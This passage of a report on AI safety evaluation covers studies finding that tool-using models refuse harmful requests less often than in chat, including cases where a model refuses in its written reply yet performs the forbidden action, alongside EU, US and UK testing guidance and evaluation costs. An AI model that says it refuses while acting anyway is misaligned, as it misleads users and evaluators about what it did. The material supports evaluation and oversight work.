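Giving the models tools and an instruction to act lowered every model's refusal rate, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points compared with chat. The agent prompt alone had little consistent effect. Chat results also poorly predicted which model would be safer as an agent. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused almost equally often in chat, but with tools Gemma refused 78.0% of the requests and Llama 9.6%.

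When the models had tools, their activations still clearly showed whether a request was harmful, but a request had to register as more harmful than in chat before the models refused it. It is uncertain exactly how much refusals fell, because another language model judged the chat answers while software checked for harmful tool requests. The researchers also turned reasoning off where they could, so the results may not hold for the large reasoning models in commercial products.

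Two other studies found the same problem. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, looked only at harmful requests that a model had refused in chat. When they gave five open models similar requests with tools available, the models made an unsafe tool request in 10% to 52% of cases. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, but it rarely used tools at all, so its rate doesn't show that it chose its actions safely. Adding safety instructions lowered the rate for all five models, but not to zero.

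Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found that models sometimes refused in their written reply but carried out the forbidden action in the same response. This happened 219 times across six models even when the prompt emphasised safety. A test that checked only the written reply would have counted these responses as safe.

Scaffolds don't always make models less safe, however. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models, both directly and in three scaffolds, for bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). ReAct and a team of agents each lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points. The third scaffold, which split each question into parts, lowered it by 7.3 points. Much of that drop may come from the test format, because splitting the questions usually removed the multiple-choice options.

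The averages also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy test, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras therefore recommends testing each combination of model and scaffold. The result doesn't conflict with the studies of refusals, because answering a question through a scaffold is different from carrying out a harmful request with tools.

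### What governments ask for

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI model from an AI system. Companies can build a model into many products, and it becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The Act has separate rules for models and systems, so both sets can apply to one product.

Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter, published by the European Commission (2025), applies to the models that pose the greatest risks, not to AI systems. But it asks developers to consider the software that people might foreseeably build around a model and how much computing power they might use to run it, so testing only the bare model would not be enough.

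The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code's rules on elicitation, which are in Appendix 3.2. Developers who sign the Code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that reduce the risk that a test misses an ability or that the model deceives the evaluators. The methods must match both what potential attackers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. These methods can include changing the scaffold, tools, prompts or amount of computation, and training the model further.

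These requirements call for more than one of the tests described above, because matching expected use takes something close to a product test and matching a skilled attacker takes strong elicitation. The second test is hard to judge under the Code because the state of the art changes whenever someone builds a better scaffold.

The Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) commits model developers to giving documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later.

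US guidance on testing is voluntary. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a draft, NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers the testing of both language models and agents, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. In August, NIST (2026) asked for comments on NIST AI 200-2, a broader draft framework for evaluating AI that also covers agentic systems, according to the American National Standards Institute (2026).

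The UK's AISI publishes its elicitation checklist for other evaluators to use. Its recommendations include a pilot study, a proper baseline and a check for obvious failures, such as an agent that can't use one of its tools. AISI also has its researchers report techniques that didn't work, so that colleagues don't waste time on them.

The International Network's guidance builds on the US draft and AISI's methods, but mainly covers automated tests of models. According to the guidance, much of its advice also applies to agents, though it refers evaluators to other sources for questions about scaffolds and long tasks. It does not cover tests of safeguards, including refusals. An evaluator could therefore follow it closely and still miss the difference between how a model refuses in chat and how it refuses as an agent.

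### Cost, and how quickly tests go out of date

The strongest practical argument against testing whole systems is that it takes too long. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and usually takes at least one to two weeks. Evaluators have to choose a scaffold, run the agent, repair broken tasks and check for cheating. METR can't test every important model, and in May 2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among those without a result.

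The product may have changed by the time the results come out. Codex averaged about 12 releases a week in one study, so nobody could run METR's full evaluation on each of them. The tests also become too easy. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, which is less than the 20-hour upper bound it used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its main cyber set, even with a small token budget.

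Evaluators keep the work manageable partly by testing less. METR chooses a scaffold using a small set of tasks before it starts the full evaluation. When it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it built on its earlier study of GPT-5 by asking whether the new model was a small improvement or differed in some way that would make the earlier conclusions unreliable. Evaluators also don't need to repeat a test after every small improvement if the earlier result left a large enough safety margin.

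This approach works less well for a product's everyday behaviour, because a small change to a prompt can have a large effect. A company can instead keep a small set of its own tasks, run it after each update, and save the full test for a new model or a major change to the scaffold. Staying on one scaffold version also stops the product from changing between tests, but it delays improvements and security fixes.

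When AISI tests models for dangerous abilities, it runs them with several budgets and checks whether the score is still rising at the largest. If it is, AISI treats the score as a minimum. Once the score levels off, a larger budget is unlikely to reveal much more in that scaffold. AISI is also developing ways to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones, but it considers whether this can work an open question. Prediction is hard because some abilities appear only at large budgets. About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks went unsolved until an agent had used at least 10 million tokens, so a smaller run would have given little sign that the model could do them.
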